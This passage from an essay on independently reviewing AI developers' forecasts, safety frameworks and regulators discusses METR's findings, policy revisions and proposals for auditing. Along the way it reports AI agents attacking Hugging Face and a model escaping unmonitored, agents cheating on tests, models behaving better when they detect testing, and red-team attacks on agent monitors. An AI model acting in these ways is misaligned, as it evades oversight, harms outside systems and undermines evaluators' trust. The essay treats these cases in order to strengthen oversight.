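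The pause probably had an even smaller effect than that, since some work continued. When OpenAI later restricted work on its Astra model, the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A forecast that assumes "no pauses" should therefore specify which models and kinds of training it covers.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data to try to separate the causes of the company's faster AI progress. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use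 of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Much of that figure comes from ruling out other causes, so it could include the effects of any that METR overlooked. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily judge between these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing.

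### What developers could publish

AI developers probably already have much of the material for a public forecast archive. A German version of METR's report, reposted on uncutnews.ch, a weak source, as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists forecasts of future models' scores among the internal data that Anthropic shared. Twice a year, each developer could give an outside archive its forecasts for a few named tests. Each forecast would include a range and the conditions it depends on, such as the test version, the tools the model may use, the budget per task and how cheating is treated. The archive would add a trend extrapolation, record the actual results and publish scores for the forecasts.

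Outsiders have already written suitable questions. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited the public to forecast the year's benchmark scores, company revenues, research speed-up and public opinion. Developers could answer the same questions with a few hours of staff time. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track how far AI is automating AI research.

Developers have good commercial reasons not to publish exact forecasts, which could reveal to rivals when a model is coming and how strong it will be. A developer could instead publish a hash of the forecast, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters it. It would then release the forecast after the model is out. It would have to release every forecast it registered this way, because otherwise it could register ten and reveal only the best. It could give computing power as a range, such as two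 to four times that of the previous model.

Forecasts about AI are harder to score when companies keep the results secret. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once METR included unreleased models. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Grading that forecast on public models alone would understate its error. Similarly, the AI Futures Project could not rule out that a company had secretly trained a much larger model in 2025, so the project's grade for computing power remains uncertain.

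Developers also influence the outcome much more directly than most forecasters do. A company that has predicted a high score on a test can train its model for that test or delay the release until the model reaches that score. To limit this, the archive could include some tests that an outside tester runs on a fixed date, using questions the developers never see.

### Capability forecasts and rare catastrophes

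A forecaster with an excellent record on AI capability may still be a poor judge of catastrophic risk. Suppose two people both correctly predict a task length of 6 hours at the end of the year, but one gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade and the other gives 0.1%. Their capability records can't show who is the better judge of risk, because they disagree about whether safeguards will work, how people will misuse the models and how governments will respond. Epoch AI's analyst makes a similar point about timelines, noting that people can expect the same benchmark results but disagree about how much those results mean.

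The 2022 tournament asked 169 forecasters for the probabilities of catastrophes and human extinction, as Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe. It also included a question about the mathematics olympiad. Graders have been able to score the forecasts on that question, but most of the extinction forecasts will never produce a useful score.

A poor record of forecasting AI capabilities may be more informative than a good one. If someone thought catastrophe unlikely because they expected AI to remain weak for decades, and it then improved much faster, they have lost part of their reason for the low estimate. The forecasting error does not determine what the new estimate should be.

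## Reviewing the safety frameworks of AI developers and the work of regulators

Outsiders can rarely score a developer's judgement that its AI will not cause a catastrophe, so they have to examine the evidence and reasoning behind it. Developers explain part of that reasoning in safety frameworks, their published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have used these frameworks as a basis for regulation.

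### How the frameworks change

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains that if one careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now commits only to measures it expects to achieve alone, and separately recommends stricter ones for the whole industry. If it had a clear lead with a highly capable model, it would still delay development until it had a strong argument that the risk was contained. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, it would not stop developing a dangerous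 model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, which will make future promises harder to trust. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. Both points seem right. Anthropic feared a situation in which a careful developer pauses while others carry on, but acknowledged that it had not yet arisen. This means Anthropic dropped the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

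Anthropic had also relaxed a rule after breaking it. In a 2024 check of its own compliance, which it still publishes (Anthropic 2026), it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. That may be correct, but models also change more in a longer interval. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% in three months and by about 180% in six.

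OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The second version said the company would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began to rewrite the framework again. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and it has since made monitoring compulsory in its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the tighter safeguards to the incident and to early evidence that the company's next model might reach the framework's highest level for hacking ability.

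### What outsiders can see

OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate the Hugging Face attack. They spent a total of six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. But Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, noted that OpenAI had decided which days counted as part of the incident.

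In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, executives from both companies, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in which they agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary. These are some of the arrangements so far, as described by METR, Zvi and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026):

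| Developer and reviewer | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: METR and Redwood (incident) | Three people, six days in total | OpenAI could remove information |
| Anthropic: METR | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information but cannot veto a report |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Narrow reviews of biological risks | Anthropic must approve publication |
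| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Selected models and tests for six weeks | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Altman's promise has so far produced much less than Amodei's. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's reviewers cannot read its internal messages, can talk only to certain people, and have not been asked to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but the first phase covers a single training run. Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

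Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three of them this autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two believe they were actually dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, their former colleagues now have a reason to say less. The IMF's evaluators have an advantage because they can interview staff without telling managers.

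### Legal duties

The law still relies heavily on what developers write about themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. California also provides for a registry of auditors, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models itself or through experts it appoints, and fine developers.

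An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework will miss whatever the framework leaves out. For example, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi finds it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report excludes hacking from its core threats, in a year when AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to go further. He outlines five measures: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. If the law required embedded evaluators, a developer could no longer end the arrangement after a critical report.

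### Five practices and their cost

The five practices below could strengthen these arrangements. AI developers compete for the people who could do these reviews, so the estimates assume that a reviewer costs $1 million a year, about two and a half times what the IMF evaluation office spends per post.

| Practice | Nearest example in AI | Who could adopt it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewer with full access | METR at Anthropic | Developers, or lawmakers by requiring it | $6 million a year for six people |
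| Standing evaluation office | Anthropic's trust, which can request reviews | Company boards and legislatures | $20 million a year for 20 people |
| Fixed review date | Yearly reviews under California law | Company boards and lawmakers | Staff time and some lost flexibility |
| Published reply to each recommendation | OpenAI's follow-up to METR's advice on one set of tests | Any developer or regulator | A few weeks of staff time |
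| Later monitoring | Anthropic's public record of its safety goals | Outside reviewers and auditors | About $115,000 for two people to repeat a three-week test |

### An outside reviewer with full access

One of METR's reviews shows why access to the evidence matters. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report, based partly on a survey of its staff, that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. It agreed only because of other evidence, some of which had appeared since the model's release.

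METR concluded that Anthropic was right. Its review was useful because it also showed that Anthropic's reasons were inadequate and might not hold for the next model. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had a limited scope, and says that it did not assess whether Anthropic was justified in leaving non-public evidence out of the report.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and omits information that an outsider would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress that could plausibly be due largely to automation. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up is just below that, but uncertain enough that the company could be on either side of the threshold. Anthropic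 activated part of the policy in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which is a weak source because it is an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report.

Even with full access, a small team can review only so much. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time trying to keep up. For example, if a developer makes 200 important safety decisions a year and five are seriously wrong, a team with time to examine 20 at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. A team three times as large could examine 60 and would have an 84% chance. Reviewers should do better than this if they can identify the riskiest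 decisions and examine those instead.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the developer without putting their own finances at risk. Anthropic pays another embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four reviewers, for over $5 billion, though Goodfire declined. Funding reviewers through a levy on all large developers, distributed by a body the developers do not control, would reduce this problem.

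Money is less of a problem for METR itself, which reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Security may be a bigger problem. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models this year and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but reviewers with access to several developers' secrets will attract attackers.

### A standing evaluation office

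No large AI developer is known to have an office like the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. Anthropic comes closest with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the company's directors. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested one for the August report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, although METR reviewed two sections. Trustees who depend on the company's briefings may not know when they need a review.

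An evaluation office could give them that knowledge. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve each risk report, then pass it to the board and the trust. The office should therefore report to the trust, which should also set its budget and appoint its director for a single term. The policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, and the same rule would have to apply to the office's staff, since an evaluator with shares could lose money by recommending a delay.

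OpenAI said it would take its findings on the Hugging Face attack to its board's Safety and Security Committee. Such a committee could employ its own evaluators instead of relying on what management brings to it. For smaller developers, a single evaluation office that reports to a legislature would cost less than one at every company, and it could compare how different developers handled the same problem.

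### A fixed review date

A five-year interval like the Federal Reserve's would be too long for AI. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in a year and more than 30,000-fold in five. Developers also have little need for a fixed date to prompt changes. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some versions made the policy stricter, such as the one that gave the trust its power to request reviews, and others loosened it. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards must protect against.

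Zvi sees flexibility as the basic principle of Anthropic's current policy, which leaves outsiders to trust the company's choices. They have no set time to examine the whole policy before it changes. The developer itself conducts the yearly review under California law, and Anthropic's policy lets the company publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

Boards could schedule a public review every year, with papers by outsiders, and start it early if capabilities have grown fourfold since the last one. At the recent pace, this would mean a review about every eight months. Developers could tighten a rule at any time but would have to wait 30 days before loosening one, so that outside reviewers could comment first. A bad rule would last a month longer, and a competitor might gain a little time. These drawbacks seem small compared with the benefit of removing the temptation to relax a rule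 just as it becomes inconvenient.

Risk reports need a quicker schedule. Anthropic publishes its reports every three to six months and promises a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks. Reviewers have trouble keeping up. METR published its reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, after Anthropic had released a newer model.

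### A published reply to each recommendation

Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to recommend ways to reduce risk, but it does not require the company to respond to each recommendation. Anthropic has nonetheless revised reports in response to criticism. METR reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report in March 2026, and published an original and an updated review of the February report on automated research. Readers can compare these documents to see what changed, but they have to work out for themselves which advice Anthropic rejected and why.

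A developer could reply to a review with a short table. For example, METR recommended that Anthropic survey more employees and give them more precise answers to choose from. Anthropic could say whether it accepts each suggestion, how many people it will survey and by when. If it refuses, it would have to give a reason, and outsiders would learn more from that than from the acceptance of a vague recommendation, which is common at the IMF. If the reason is confidential, the company could explain it in full to the reviewer, who would say publicly whether it was convincing. METR can already comment on Anthropic's redactions in this way.

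OpenAI has done something similar at least once. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on how OpenAI tested its freely downloadable gpt-oss models, together with OpenAI's follow-up. This suggests that neither cost nor secrecy is the main obstacle. A company that publishes its refusal to follow a recommendation could be embarrassed if the risk it dismissed later materialises, which is also the best reason to require companies to publish their refusals.

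### Later monitoring

Anthropic publishes its safety goals and reports the outcomes. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says it met the goal on 6 October, and gives the original wording and the method of comparison. This is better than counting completed actions, because the goal was to achieve a result. However, Anthropic set the goal, ran the test and judged the result itself.

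Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers compliance and "not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it even if its safeguards did not work.

Outsiders would learn more about a developer's progress from repeated tests than from a count of completed repairs. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents in March 2026, and two people, one of them from Redwood, did the same at OpenAI in October. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. Six months later, the reviewers could try the old attacks again and add an equal number of new ones. If one of ten old attacks still worked but six of ten new ones did, the developer would have fixed most of the holes it was told about without making the system much safer. Its progress would look excellent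 if it reported only that it had completed nine of ten recommended repairs.

### Reviewing regulators and public institutes

Regulators and public AI institutes, like the developers they oversee, can clear a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, and usually only the first mistake becomes visible. If a regulator blocks a model, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm, just as nobody observes the inflation that a rate rise prevented.

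The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether its AI Office has enough powers and resources. The fixed date is useful, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the European Court of Auditors would be a more independent reviewer. Britain's National Audit Office could examine the country's AI Security Institute, and the US Government Accountability Office could report to Congress on the institute's American counterpart. These auditors know how to investigate an agency, but they would need technical staff to judge its tests.

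One way to judge a regulator's tests is to plant some of the answers. Reviewers could give an institute 20 models, ten of which they have secretly altered to contain a dangerous behaviour. Suppose the institute detects eight of the ten and wrongly flags two of the others. That looks impressive, but if only one in 50 real models has such a flaw, then

share of alarms that are real = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.075

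and only about one alarm in 13 is real. The regulator should then follow an alarm with a more careful test before it blocks a model. Ten models of each kind are too few for precise estimates, but even rough ones would be more than most regulators have.

A second method is to have another team assess a random sample of models without seeing the first team's results. Frequent disagreement would show that at least one team was unreliable. Agreement would be weaker evidence of reliability, because both teams might make the same mistake, as forecasters did about inflation in 2021.

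### Where the comparison with central banks fails

An AI developer that becomes more cautious after a review might lose customers to a competitor, which a central bank would not, and its employees and investors might see their shares lose value. The clauses about competitors make this worse, because a developer that wants to release a risky model has an interest in believing that a rival already has one as good. A reviewer with access to several companies could judge this more fairly. Such an arrangement is at least possible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could confirm that two models were comparable without revealing how either company built its model.

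Secrecy may be easier to deal with than competition. The Bank of England keeps its meeting transcripts private for eight years, but many commercial secrets about AI models probably lose most of their value within two or three. Developers could give reviewers full records now and publish most of them two or three years later. They would have to keep some details secret for longer, such as how to get around safeguards against biological weapons.

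The hardest difference to overcome is that central banks learn from crises that they and the economy survive. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to review it. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety, like a run of quiet years at a central bank. Even if each release had almost a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 5% chance of getting through 50 releases without one. New models also differ from old ones, so past releases may be even weaker evidence.

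Reviewers therefore have to learn from smaller failures. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log incidents in which AI agents misbehave and to let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. This would help to the extent that minor and catastrophic failures share causes. If an agent cheats on a test because of how its developer trained it, that may be a useful warning of worse behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about whether a terrorist could use the model to make a weapon.

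Developers have a great advantage over central banks because they can run experiments. Nobody can replay 2021 with higher interest rates, but a developer can run the same model thousands of times and change one safeguard at a time. If a monitoring system catches 190 of 200 planted attempts at sabotage, its detection rate for that kind of attempt is about 95%, give or take three percentage points. Reviewers can also test another system on the same attempts instead of guessing what it would have caught.

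Such precision can mislead if real misuse or misbehaviour differs from the planted kind. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results apply outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that the problem grows when evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment. Reviewers can look for this effect by comparing how often a model misbehaves in tests with how often monitors catch it misbehaving in ordinary use.
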